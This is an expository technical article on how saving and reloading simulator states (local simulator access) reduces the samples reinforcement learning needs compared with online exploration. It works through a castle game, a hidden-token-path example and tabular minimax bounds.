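# What Local Simulator Access Saves in Reinforcement Learning Compared with Online Exploration

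## Kinds of access to an environment and how samples are counted

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program, or learner, takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Much of this learning happens in simulators, such as game emulators, physics engines for robot arms and driving simulators. Unlike the real world, most simulators can save the current situation and load it again later, so the learner can try a different action from the same point.

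*Local simulator access* lets a learner return to states it has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan et al., 2023) observes that most algorithms do not use this ability and instead treat a simulator as if it were the real world, starting every attempt from the beginning. Local access can reduce the number of samples needed exponentially or not at all, depending on what the learner may do, what it knows beforehand and how samples are counted.

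### A small game

A player starts at a castle gate and makes three moves. The first move goes left to a courtyard or right to a ditch. In the courtyard, the player can walk through an open door into the kitchen or pick a lock, which leads to a vault half the time and a corridor otherwise. From the ditch, either move leads to a cellar. The third move collects the points in the room, which are 1 in the vault, 0.6 in the kitchen, 0.55 in the cellar and 0 in the corridor.

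This is a finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (the rooms), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Here H is 3. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Two functions measure how good it is. The value V^π(x) is the total reward that the player can expect from state x onward when following π. The action value Q^π(x, a) is the same expectation when the player first takes action a in x and follows π afterwards. In symbols, for a state x at step h,

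V^π(x) = E[r_h + … + r_H | x_h = x, then follow π],

Q^π(x, a) = E[r_h + … + r_H | x_h = x, a_h = a, then follow π].

Picking the lock is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 and the kitchen is worth 0.6, so the optimal policy π\* goes left and then to the kitchen. Its value functions are written V\* and Q\*, with V\*(gate) = 0.6, Q\*(gate, left) = 0.6 and Q\*(gate, right) = 0.55. A policy that goes left and picks the lock has an expected value of 0.5, which is 0.1 below the optimum, so it is ε-optimal for ε = 0.1. The usual goal is to find an ε-optimal policy. The suboptimality gap is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any worse action, over all states. In this game it is 0.05, at the gate.

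Papers scale rewards differently, and this changes what ε means. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) keeps the total reward of an episode between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so in an episode of H = 100 steps the same ε is a thousandth of the maximum. Many bounds grow as 1/ε², so switching conventions can change a bound by a factor of H². The standard of comparison also varies. Mhammedi and colleagues measure the shortfall against the best possible policy, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure it against the best policy in a given set, which may be much weaker.

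### Five kinds of access

The learner does not know the probabilities or rewards in advance and must learn about them from experience. The kinds of access differ in which states each stretch of experience may start from.

| Access | Where experience may begin | In the castle game |
|---|---|---|
| Online access | The initial state distribution | Every attempt starts at the gate |
| Local simulator access | The initial distribution, or any state seen before | The player may also load any earlier save |
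| Generative model | Any state and action, seen or not, for one transition | The player may ask what the lock does before finding the courtyard |
| μ-resets | The initial distribution, or a random state from a supplied distribution μ | A button drops the player in a random room |
| Hybrid resets | Every starting point that a local simulator or μ-resets would allow | The game has both the saves and the button |

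The word "reset" covers two operations here. In the ordinary sense, an online learner resets when an episode ends and the environment returns to the start. In most programming toolkits, the "reset" command does only this. (Some older theory uses a harsher setting, a single unbroken run with no return even to the start.) Local simulator access adds a reset to a state the learner chooses. A simulator supports this if it can save its complete internal state to memory and load it again. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that such checkpointing is widely available and that general techniques can add it where it is missing.

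*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines a generative model as one that returns an independent draw of the next state at each query. A loaded save has to meet the same condition, and some checkpoints fail it because they also restore the simulator's random number generator. The lock then opens on every reload or on none, so a thousand reloads in the courtyard yield one sample.

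Papers differ in how long the learner can keep returning to a state it has visited. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner play an episode to the end, pick any state it visited in that episode, play on from there to step H, and repeat this as often as it likes. The paper compares this to save files in a video game. Once the learner ends the episode, it can no longer return to those states, and the next episode begins from a state it did not choose. Mhammedi and colleagues instead let the learner begin any episode from any state it has ever encountered. Their learner could start episode 400 from a state it reached in episode 4, while a learner under the 2021 protocol would have to reach that state again through play.

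The narrower version needs less memory because it uses saves from the current episode only. An archive of every state can outgrow memory, so Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues kept theirs in a queue that drops the oldest entries. If the game always begins in the same state, the two versions differ less than they appear to. The protocol of Li and colleagues sets no limit on restarts in an episode, and the learner may return to the starting state. Read literally, the protocol allows a learner to stay in one endless episode and keep all its saves. The restriction matters when starting states vary from episode to episode. In either case, an algorithm that needs only the narrower permission also runs under the wider one.

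A generative model gives the learner more access than both and is much harder to supply. Yin, Hao and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that moves objects. Positions, orientations and velocities describe the state completely, and in principle a learner could choose any values for these. But if it knows only the permitted range of each value, it will often choose physically impossible combinations, such as one object inside another. Video games raise the same difficulty because few arrangements of pixels are frames of the game. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (2022) notes more generally that the set of states is often computationally difficult to describe. Local access avoids the problem because the learner returns only to states that the simulator has already produced, which must be valid.

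The μ-reset protocol comes from a different line of work. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The learner receives a distribution μ over states, or one distribution for each step, and can start a run from a state drawn from it. How much this helps depends on how well μ covers the states that policies reach, which theorists measure by a number called concentrability. Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced hybrid resets in 2025.

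Some of these kinds of access can reproduce others. A learner with a local simulator has online access if it never uses its saves. A learner with a generative model can reproduce a local simulator by querying only states it has already met and chaining the answers together, one query per step. Hybrid resets can reproduce both a local simulator and μ-resets, but neither of those two can reproduce the other. The random-room button may drop the player in the vault before the player knows how to get there, which a save file cannot do. But in a game with billions of states, the button will hardly ever produce the same state twice, so the player cannot rely on it to retry from a given position.

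Generative models and hybrid resets are harder to rank. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe generative access as perhaps the strongest possible, but a few pages later call hybrid resets the strongest. With a generative model, a learner can sample from states it has never reached. A good μ provides information about where to explore, and they construct an environment in which a learner with a generative model needs exponentially many queries to recover that information.

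An algorithm that succeeds with one kind of access also succeeds with any kind that can simulate that access. Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction, so if no algorithm can solve a problem with a generative model, none can solve it with a local simulator or online access.

### Counting samples

Sample complexity is the amount of experience a learner needs to find an ε-optimal policy, and papers mainly measure it in episodes or transitions. Mhammedi and colleagues count episodes, including runs that start from a loaded state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do the same but call each one a "sample", which they define as a partial trajectory from wherever it starts to step H. A transition is a single step from one state to the next. It is the natural unit for a generative model, since each query returns exactly one.

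Li and colleagues count episodes (N), paths (K) and transitions (T) separately, and an example shows why. Suppose that episodes last H = 100 steps and a learner plays one full episode, then restarts 200 times from a state at step 90. N is 1, but K is 201 because it includes every restart. A restart from step h adds H − h transitions, here 10, so T is about 100 + 200 · 10 = 2,100. An online learner has to play 200 more full episodes to reach step 90 another 200 times, for a total of 20,100 transitions, assuming it reaches the same state every time.

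The comparison is therefore 1 against 201 when the unit is N, 201 against 201 when it is paths, and 2,100 against 20,100 when it is transitions. N does not count restarts, so any method that uses them heavily will look far more sample-efficient than it is. Counting paths treats a short segment the same as a full episode, so the saving disappears. Counting transitions includes each restarted segment at its actual length, which makes it the fair basis for comparing a method with resets to one without. Li and colleagues make the related point that, with a fixed total budget, every revisit to one state leaves fewer samples for other episodes.

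Theorists often treat the choice as unimportant because the two units never differ by more than a factor of H. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Li (2025), explicitly ignores such factors. This does no harm when the separation is between 2^H samples and H³ samples. But the choice matters a good deal to someone whose episodes last five thousand steps and who wants to know whether resets will reduce the number of samples by a factor of ten or a thousand. A claimed saving of a factor of H or less could come from the choice of unit alone, so it is worth checking which unit was used.

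Samples are also counted separately from computing time. Yin, Hao and colleagues distinguish the query cost, which is the number of calls to the simulator, from the computation cost, which is all the arithmetic and logic the learner performs. They call an algorithm query-efficient if its query cost does not depend on the number of states and grows only polynomially in the other quantities, such as the horizon and the number of actions. A query-efficient algorithm can still be far too slow to run. If someone already has a complete model of the environment, they can generate samples from it, which requires only computation. Mhammedi and colleagues note that any computationally efficient method for local simulator access is then also an efficient way to plan with that model.

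### Whether the final policy needs the simulator

The policy that training produces may or may not need the simulator to choose actions. "In the courtyard, go to the kitchen" is a policy that the player can follow with no further help. "In any room, save the game, try each move a hundred times, reload, and take the move that did best" is also a policy, but the player needs a save file to follow it. Mhammedi and colleagues call a policy non-executable, with sample complexity n, if choosing an action in a state takes n queries to the local simulator. The second policy needs at least 200 queries for each decision, in addition to any queries used in training.

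Game-playing programs often work this way. AlphaGo and its successors search through possible continuations before each move, which they can do because the rules of Go are as available during a match as in training. A robot policy trained in simulation and then installed in a factory is in a different position, because the factory can't be returned to a saved state. The robot may also have to act faster than any search could finish. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues cite the need for fast responses during deployment as a reason to confine resets to training.

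Mhammedi and colleagues say their assumptions about the learner's function class can be slightly weaker if the final policy may query the simulator. A guarantee for such non-executable policies may therefore not carry over to a deployed system, even when the access during training is the same. Some papers use "offline planning" when the simulator is available only in training and "online planning" when it is also available in use. Neither term refers to online access or to offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner works from a fixed set of recorded data. For online planning, the relevant number is how many queries each decision takes. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) accordingly defines query cost as the expected number of queries per planning step.

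### What the learner knows in advance

Without prior knowledge, even strong access to the environment helps little in the worst case. Li's thesis reports that for some sets Π of candidate policies, a learner with a generative model needs on the order of min(A^H, |Π|, |X| · A)/ε² samples, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps, |Π| the number of candidates and |X| the number of states. The three terms correspond to three crude methods: playing random action sequences, testing every candidate policy separately, and learning every entry of a table of states and actions. A learner with online access can nearly match this bound using the same methods, so the generative model saves almost no samples in this case. With two actions and a hundred steps, A^H is about 10^30, and the other terms can also be impractically large, so useful guarantees need assumptions.

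Most of these concern a function class, the set of functions among which the learner searches, such as all the functions a certain neural network can represent. Realizability means that the class contains the target, which is most commonly Q\*. Li and colleagues study the linear case, in which each state and action comes with a known list of d numbers, its features, and Q\* is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights for each step. In a game with a million states, 10 actions and 50 steps, a full table of Q\* has 500 million entries, but with 20 features per step the learner has only 1,000 weights to find.

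A stronger assumption is that the class contains the action values of every policy. Yin, Hao and colleagues use it in linear form. It can fail even when Q\* is realizable, as the castle game shows. Suppose each state and action has a single feature, equal to its Q\* value, so that a weight of 1 gives Q\* exactly. At the gate, the feature is 0.6 for left and 0.55 for right, but the policy that picks the lock has values of 0.5 and 0.55, and no single weight on the feature gives both.

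Bellman completeness concerns the step by which many algorithms learn. The Bellman backup takes a guess f about values at step h + 1 and turns it into a guess about step h:

(T f)(x, a) = E[r_h + max over a′ of f(x′, a′)],

where x′ is the random next state. The class is complete if the backup of every function in it is again in the class. Suppose that the class for the castle game has two members, the true Q\* and a variant that is identical except that it puts the vault at 0.8. Backing up the variant gives the lock a value of ½ · 0.8 = 0.4. Both members put it at 0.5, so the result lies outside the class. Q\* is still realizable, yet completeness has failed because of one wrong candidate. This makes completeness an awkward thing to hope for. Realizability can only improve as a class grows, but a larger network may lose completeness that a smaller one had.

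Completeness holds in linear MDPs, which are environments whose rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in known features. The expected value of any function of the next state is then also linear in those features, so the backup of any function is linear. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) works with an approximate form of completeness and shows that it is strictly more general than the linear MDP assumption.

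Sometimes the learner has no class of value functions, only a set Π of candidate policies. Policy realizability means that Π contains π\*. Policy completeness is the stronger condition that, for every policy π in Π and every step h, Π contains a policy whose actions at step h are the best ones according to Q^π. Suppose Π holds two policies that both go left at the gate, after which one continues to the kitchen and the other picks the lock. The kitchen policy is π\*, so Π is realizable. But if the player is going to pick the lock, going right at the gate is better than going left (0.55 against 0.5). Neither policy goes right, so Π is not complete. Adding a third policy, which goes right at the gate and would pick the lock if it reached the courtyard, makes Π complete.

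A function class that contains Q\* provides more information than a policy class that contains π\*. Taking the best action according to each function in the class always yields a set of policies that contains π\*. The reverse construction is impossible because a policy specifies which action to take but not the action's value.

### What to settle before choosing a method

The kind of access available depends first on whether the simulator can save and reload its complete state, whether a reloaded state produces fresh random outcomes, and whether saves survive the end of an episode. If someone can also describe the valid states well enough to query unseen ones, a generative model is available. Recorded games or expert demonstrations may provide starting states to use as μ.

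It may be reasonable to assume that a network can represent Q\*, but much less so that it can represent the values of every policy or that the functions it can represent are closed under Bellman backups. If one has only a list of candidate policies, it matters whether π\* is likely to be on the list and whether improving a policy on the list gives another policy on the list. It also helps to know whether the best action usually has a clearly higher value than the others, and whether the states are few enough to fit in a table.

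Finally, settings differ in whether the policy may query the simulator once deployed, and in how long it can spend on each decision. A chess program can search before every move, but a robot arm with ten milliseconds to react to a slipping part needs a response computed in advance.

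## How returning to a state saves samples, with a worked example

Suppose the vault in the castle game leads to more rooms. To explore them, an online learner has to start at the gate every time, go left and pick the lock, which fails half the time. A learner that can return to a saved state in the vault only has to get there once. Keeping progress like this is the most familiar way resets save samples.

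Resets also let the learner draw several next states from one state. By reloading the courtyard and trying to pick the lock a hundred times, the player can estimate well how often it opens. The courtyard is easy to reach, so little of this saving comes from keeping progress. Repeated draws matter most when states hardly ever repeat, for instance when each state is a camera image, because an online learner then sees only one next state for each state it visits, however long it plays. Mhammedi and colleagues use repeated draws to avoid the double-sampling problem, a bias that arises when a learner checks its value estimates against only one next state.

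The last saving comes from measuring a state's value again after the policy changes. An old estimate of the courtyard's value may be wrong once the policy for later rooms changes. The player can load the save at the courtyard and play on under the new policy. RVFS (Recursive Value Function Search), an algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues, keeps a list of state-action pairs and plays on from them again as its policy changes, to test whether its value estimates still hold.

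Of these three savings, the one from keeping progress is the easiest to calculate by hand, and a 30-step example is enough to show how large it can be.

### A hidden path of tokens

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, called the prefix, then draws one and adds it to the end. The prefix is the state, and a rollout, which is a run from the empty prefix to a text of H tokens, corresponds to an episode.

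In Rege's hidden-path family, the learner must find a secret string of H tokens by sampling from a model with K possible tokens. As long as the text matches the secret string, the correct next token has probability p₊ and every other token has a smaller probability p₋. After the first wrong token, all K tokens are equally likely for the rest of the rollout, so later tokens carry no information about the string. Rege intends this to represent a fragile chain of reasoning, in which one mistake leaves the model with no useful guidance.

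With K = 10 tokens, H = 30 steps and p₊ = 0.5, the nine wrong tokens share the other half of the probability equally, so p₋ is 1/18, or about 0.056. Rege describes the preference for the correct token as mild, although here that token is nine times as likely as any wrong one. Even so, a rollout gets the first 29 tokens right with probability 0.5^29, which is about 1 in 537 million.

### The cost of always starting at the root

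Without resets, every query starts a new rollout from the empty prefix, which Rege calls the root, and the learner sees only what happens along that rollout. Suppose the learner already knows the first 29 tokens and has narrowed the last one down to two candidates. The two corresponding models differ only at the prefix made of the 29 correct tokens. A rollout that misses this prefix is equally probable under both models, so it is no evidence for either.

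Rege turns this into a bound. Write Reach for the probability that a rollout visits a prefix where the two models differ. The learner's observations from one rollout then have nearly the same distribution under both models. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most Reach. After q rollouts it is at most q · Reach, even if the learner adapts its queries to earlier answers. If both candidates are equally likely beforehand, the learner's chance of naming the right one is at most

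½ + ½ · q · Reach.

To be right two times in three, it therefore needs q · Reach to be at least 1/3. In the hidden-path family, Reach is p₊^(H−1), so

q ≥ 1 / (3 · p₊^(H−1)) = 2^29 / 3 ≈ 179 million rollouts.

The bound is close to what a learner can achieve. A learner that observes the model's full next-token probabilities at every prefix along a rollout can identify the answer as soon as one rollout reaches the 29th correct token. Otherwise, it guesses. It needs a one-in-three chance of reaching that token at least once, which takes about 218 million rollouts.

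Many commercial interfaces return more than the text, such as the log probability of each generated token or the most likely alternatives. Rege proves that the same bound holds for all of these interfaces. The extra output depends only on the rollout and the model's probabilities along it, so it gives no information about prefixes that the rollout did not visit.

### Recovering the path one token at a time

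Rege then allows a limited form of reset. The learner begins at the empty prefix, and each later query must use either a prefix it has already queried or one that adds a single token to such a prefix. Each query returns a fresh draw of the next token. The learner can therefore reach a prefix of 29 tokens only by building it one token at a time.

The recovery algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw m tokens from the empty prefix and count how often each one appears.
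2. Take the most frequent token as the first token of the path.
3. Move to the prefix that ends in this token, draw m more, and again take the most frequent.
4. Continue until the path has H tokens.

The algorithm extends a prefix only with tokens it has sampled from that prefix, so every prefix it loads is a state it has already seen. Ordinary local simulator access is therefore enough to run it.

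Rege shows that the algorithm recovers the whole path with probability at least 1 − δ if

m = ⌈(2/Δ²) · ln(H(K − 1)/δ)⌉, where Δ = p₊ − p₋.

For a failure probability δ of 0.05, the arithmetic is:

- Δ = 1/2 − 1/18 = 4/9, so 2/Δ² = 10.125.
- H(K − 1)/δ = 30 · 9/0.05 = 5,400, and ln 5,400 ≈ 8.594.
- m = ⌈10.125 · 8.594⌉ = ⌈87.02⌉ = 88 draws per step.
- The total is 30 · 88 = 2,640 draws.

The formula comes from comparing the correct token with one rival at a time. Each draw scores +1 if it is the correct token, −1 if it is the rival and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent draws falls from its expected value, then shows that the rival is drawn at least as often as the correct token with probability at most exp(−mΔ²/2). With 88 draws, this bound is about 0.00017. Nine rivals at each of 30 steps make 270 possible mistakes,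 and their bounds add up to about 0.045, just under the target.

Far fewer than 88 draws per step would usually be enough, since the correct token typically appears about 44 times and each other token about 5 times. The extra draws guard against a wrong choice, which would take the learner off the path. All draws there are uniform, so the algorithm would go on choosing tokens at random without detecting the error. A user could add a check for whether any token stands out, since off the path each should appear about 9 times in 88 draws.

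The bound of 179 million is in full rollouts of 30 tokens each, or about 5.4 billion tokens, while the 2,640 draws are single tokens. The learner without resets therefore needs about two million times as many tokens. The bound also applies to a learner that only has to choose between two candidates for the last token and may be wrong a third of the time, whereas the algorithm finds all 30 tokens and fails at most one time in twenty.

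The same formulas show how the costs grow:

| Steps (H) | Probability of the correct token | Full rollouts needed without resets, at least | Draws per step with resets | Total draws with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 171 | 76 | 760 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 179 million | 88 | 2,640 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 95 | 5,700 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 1,393 | 41,790 |

Doubling the length of the path roughly doubles the number of samples needed with resets, but multiplies the bound without resets by about a billion. Both learners also need more samples when the preference for the correct token is weaker. With resets, lowering that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the number of samples by 16, because the learner needs more draws to distinguish the correct token from the alternatives. Without resets, it reduces the chance of getting through each of the 29 earlier steps correctly,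 and these reductions multiply.

Once the learner can return to a prefix, more informative answers help. If the interface gives the most likely next token at a chosen prefix, the learner needs one query per step, or 30 in total. Rege also uses a variant of the hidden path to prove an exponential gap for post-training, in which developers adjust a trained language model to earn rewards.

A related gap appears in online prediction, where a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time with the help of a simulator. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) compares simulators that can continue a given history with simulators that produce only fresh sequences. When one of the learner's candidate rules is perfect and the simulator is exact, the ability to continue a history reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of candidate rules is.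 This saves computation, but the slower method, which uses fresh sequences, has a better guarantee on prediction errors.

### A learner that can choose its actions

The factor of two million does not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning, where an online learner chooses its own actions. In Rege's example, the learner without resets can only watch the model draw tokens and wait for 29 correct ones in a row. If it could choose tokens and already knew the first 12, it would repeat them and reach step 13 with certainty.

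If the learner runs the recovery algorithm but has to replay the known prefix from the root before every draw, a draw at step t takes t tokens. The total is then 88 · (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 40,920 tokens instead of 2,640. Resets still reduce the total by a factor of about 15, but the gap is no longer exponential.

Theorists usually illustrate this point with a *combination lock*. In the version from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the states form a chain and there are two actions. The good action leads to the next state and the bad one to a dead end, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. A learner that chooses at random picks the good action at all H steps with probability 2^−H. Some standard algorithms do no better. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the construction back at least to Koenig and Simmons, gives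 the example of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of action values and updates it from observed rewards. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero until the learner happens to reach the end of the chain, because every reward before then is zero.

An online learner can avoid this by being optimistic, which means assuming that anything it has not tried leads to the best outcome consistent with its experience. In the lock, such a learner repeats the actions it knows to be good and tries something new at the first step where it is unsure. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through a similar problem on a grid. With 50 steps, random exploration needs 2^50 episodes on average, or about 10^15, to reach a treasure chest. The optimistic learner needs at most 50, because in each episode it learns the right move in at least one more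 position.

For comparison with the hidden path, take a lock with 30 steps and 10 actions per step. An optimistic online learner fails at most nine times at each step, so it opens the lock within 30 · 9 + 1 = 271 episodes, or 8,130 transitions if every episode runs to its end. A learner that can return to saved states needs at most 10 tries per step, or 300 transitions. That is a reduction by a factor of about 27, slightly less than H = 30, and it could matter a good deal when the simulator is slow.

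Optimism also works when transitions are random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* analyses UCB-VI (Upper Confidence Bound Value Iteration), which counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step. It adds a bonus to each value estimate, which shrinks as the count grows. With S states and A actions, the algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy over T episodes of H steps grows no faster than H · S · √(A · T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall therefore falls below ε after roughly H²S²A/ε² episodes, which is polynomial in H, S, A and 1/ε.

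### When progress is expensive to repeat

The optimistic learner does well in the lock because it can repeat its progress reliably. Resets help more when it cannot, which can happen if the environment randomly throws the learner out. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, construct an environment in which every action leads to a dead end with probability at least 1/2. To reach the last of 30 levels, the learner has to survive 29 times in a row, which happens at most once in 537 million episodes on average. The number is the same as in the hidden path, but here no choice of actions can improve it. If the learner saves after each success, it can retry from the level it has reached. Most actions leave at least a 1/6 chance of survival, so it needs at most six tries per level on average, or 174 in all.

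However, a hard-to-reach state does not by itself make a problem hard. If every policy reaches a room at most once in 537 million episodes, a prize of 1 in that room adds less than two billionths to the value of any policy, so the learner can ignore it. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this fact to limit exploration to "significant" states, which some policy reaches with more than a chosen probability. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) notes that even large errors in estimating the transitions from a rarely visited state barely affect the value.

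In the environment of Wang and colleagues, one hidden action is the best choice in every state except the dead end, and the number of actions is exponentially large. The rewards on earlier levels give no information about which action it is unless the learner happens to play it. On the last level, the rewards for other actions also depend on the hidden action. The learner therefore needs information from a level it almost never reaches to choose well at the first step. If there were only a few actions, it could try them all at the start.

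Progress is also hard to repeat when the learner cannot recognise where it is. The optimistic learner in the lock needs to know which actions it has already tried in the current state and when it has reached the dead end. If every state, including the dead end, looks different on each visit, the learner cannot tell after an episode with no reward which of its 30 actions was wrong, and it has to guess whole combinations again. A save restores one view of a state but does not reveal which state it is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a lock of this kind to show the result mentioned earlier, that even a generative model is not enough for a learner with only a set of candidate policies.

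## Small state spaces: checking whether resets help at all

When there are few enough states to list in a table, a learner always knows which state it is in and can count how often each action led to each next state. An online learner can then repeat its progress deliberately, as it does in the combination lock. For one standard setting, theorists have shown that a simulator saves at most constant and logarithmic factors on the hardest problems of this kind.

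The setting has S states, A actions and H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is time-dependent, which means that the transition probabilities may change from one step to the next. The learner therefore faces S · A · H unknown distributions, one for each combination of state, action and step. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the minimax sample complexity, which is the number of samples that the best algorithm needs on the hardest environment. It is of order

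S · A · H⁴ / ε² transitions

with a generative model, and of the same order with online access. Local simulator access lies between the two, so the same figure holds for it.

### Equal samples, then planning

With a generative model, the simplest possible method is already optimal:

1. Draw N next states for every combination of state, action and step.
2. Use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
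3. Find the best policy for this estimated model by applying the Bellman backup from the last step to the first.

*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that this plain method is minimax-optimal at any target accuracy. The method needs N of order H³/ε², ignoring a logarithmic factor. Multiplying this by the S · A · H combinations gives the total above.

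A cruder argument gives H⁴/ε² draws per combination, a factor of H more than needed. Errors from H steps can add up, so each step seems to need an accuracy of ε/H. Values range up to H, so Hoeffding's inequality gives about (H / (ε/H))² = H⁴/ε² draws. This argument allows a variance of H² at every step, which adds up to H³ over the episode. But the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance, which is the sum of what the separate steps contribute, is at most H². Using this tighter bound removes one factor of H.

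The plan can be good even when the estimated model is quite poor. With 1,000 states, 20 steps and ε = 10, the formula gives N = 80 before logarithmic factors. This is far too few draws to estimate 1,000 separate probabilities, but planning requires only the average value of the next state, which is much easier to estimate.

### Why optimism keeps up

An online learner can't draw the same number of samples from every combination, so it explores optimistically, using bonuses that shrink with the number of visits. In the version of UCB-VI that Chen and colleagues analyse, the bonus for a combination visited n times is roughly √(variance/n), where "variance" means the variance of the next state's estimated value. The learner updates its model and policy after every episode.

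The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the learner never underestimates an action's value. Its estimate of its own policy's value is therefore at least the optimal value, so in each episode it falls short of the optimum by at most the amount it overestimated. Most of this overestimate comes from the bonuses along the path it took. An episode can go badly only if it passes through state-action combinations the learner has rarely tried, and each visit raises their counts.

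Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound by adding up the bonuses over K episodes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the sum into two parts:

- The sum of 1/n over all visits grows only logarithmically for each combination, so it is about S · A · H in total.
- The variances add up to about H² per episode, for the same reason as before, or K · H² in total.

The total shortfall, called the regret, is then at most about √(SAH · KH²) = √(SAH³K). Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode, which falls to ε after K = SAH³/ε² episodes. If the learner picks one of its K policies at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is this average. Each episode has H transitions, so the total is again SAH⁴/ε² transitions. Rarely reached states keep large bonuses, but they add little to the sum because few paths pass through them.

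The environment behind the lower bound helps show why resets save so little. The learner starts in one of S/2 live states and earns 1 per step until it falls into a dead end. Every action has about a 1/H chance of causing a fall, but at each step one action lowers that chance by order ε/H². With H = 20 and ε = 1, the learner has to tell a 5% risk from one of about 4.75%. This takes on the order of (1/H) / (ε/H²)² = H³/ε² = 8,000 observations per action, for each live state and each step.

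Online access is only a small handicap here. With a 5% risk of dying at each step, the learner survives for about 13 of the 20 steps on average, and each of those steps gives it an observation it still needs. Loading a save at step 15 would give the same kind of observation, one transition at a time. In the combination lock, however, an online learner learns nothing new from the steps it replays, so resets could save a factor of nearly H. The minimax bounds do not rule out such savings on easier environments.

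Published tables disagree on the lower bound. Doriguello's *Improved Quantum Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Under a Generative Model* (2026) lists only SAH³/ε² for time-dependent problems, which would leave room for a better algorithm. Chen and colleagues cite a matching bound of SAH⁴/ε² by Domingues and colleagues (2021). The calculation above supports the larger bound, since the learner has to find the safer action separately at each of the H steps.

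### A worked example

This example uses S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, a horizon of H = 20 steps and a target error of ε = 1. The total reward in an episode is at most 20, so ε is 5% of the maximum. There are 200,000 combinations of state, action and step. The figures below leave out constants and logarithms. The online column is for MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), a refinement of UCB-VI that replans only when the number of visits to some combination reaches a power of two.

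| | Generative model, equal samples | Online access, MVP |
|---|---|---|
| Experience collected | 8,000 draws of each combination | 80 million episodes |
| Transitions | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Times the learner computes a plan | 1 | Up to about 3 million |
| Where the policy is within ε of the best | From every state at every step | On average over the starting states |

The theorems show only that the two totals grow in the same way, so doubling the number of states or halving ε should increase both by about the same factor. The proof for MVP also multiplies the number of episodes by 40,000 and several logarithms, so it can't be used to predict the length of an actual run. In practice, one method could easily need several times as many samples as the other.

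### What a simulator still changes

Until recently, the online guarantee was much weaker at moderate accuracy. The regret bound that Azar and colleagues proved for UCB-VI in 2017 has an additional term of order S²AH³, which is 80 billion in the example. The bound therefore guarantees an average shortfall below 1 only after about 80 billion episodes, a thousand times more than the table shows. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed this term by analysing MVP. MVP updates its model so rarely that past data can affect later estimates in far fewer ways, and the proof can cover all of them. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows whether UCB-VI needs the extra episodes or whether its analysis is just loose.

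Guarantees for generative models had a similar problem. In discounted problems, which have no fixed last step, each reward is weighted γ times as much as the one before. Earlier guarantees for these problems held only above about SA/(1 − γ)² samples, and *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* lowered this threshold to SA/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and the same 1,000 states and 10 actions, the threshold falls from 4 million samples to 200,000.

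For some kinds of problem, it is not yet known how well online algorithms can do. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, a draw made for one step is informative about all of them, so the optimal total with a generative model falls to SAH³/ε², or 80 million transitions in the example. UCB-VI matches this rate once it has played enough episodes. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it remains open whether any online algorithm can match it from the first episode, and that the same question is open for discounted problems. A simulator might therefore still have an advantage on these problems when samples are scarce, though no one has proved that it does.

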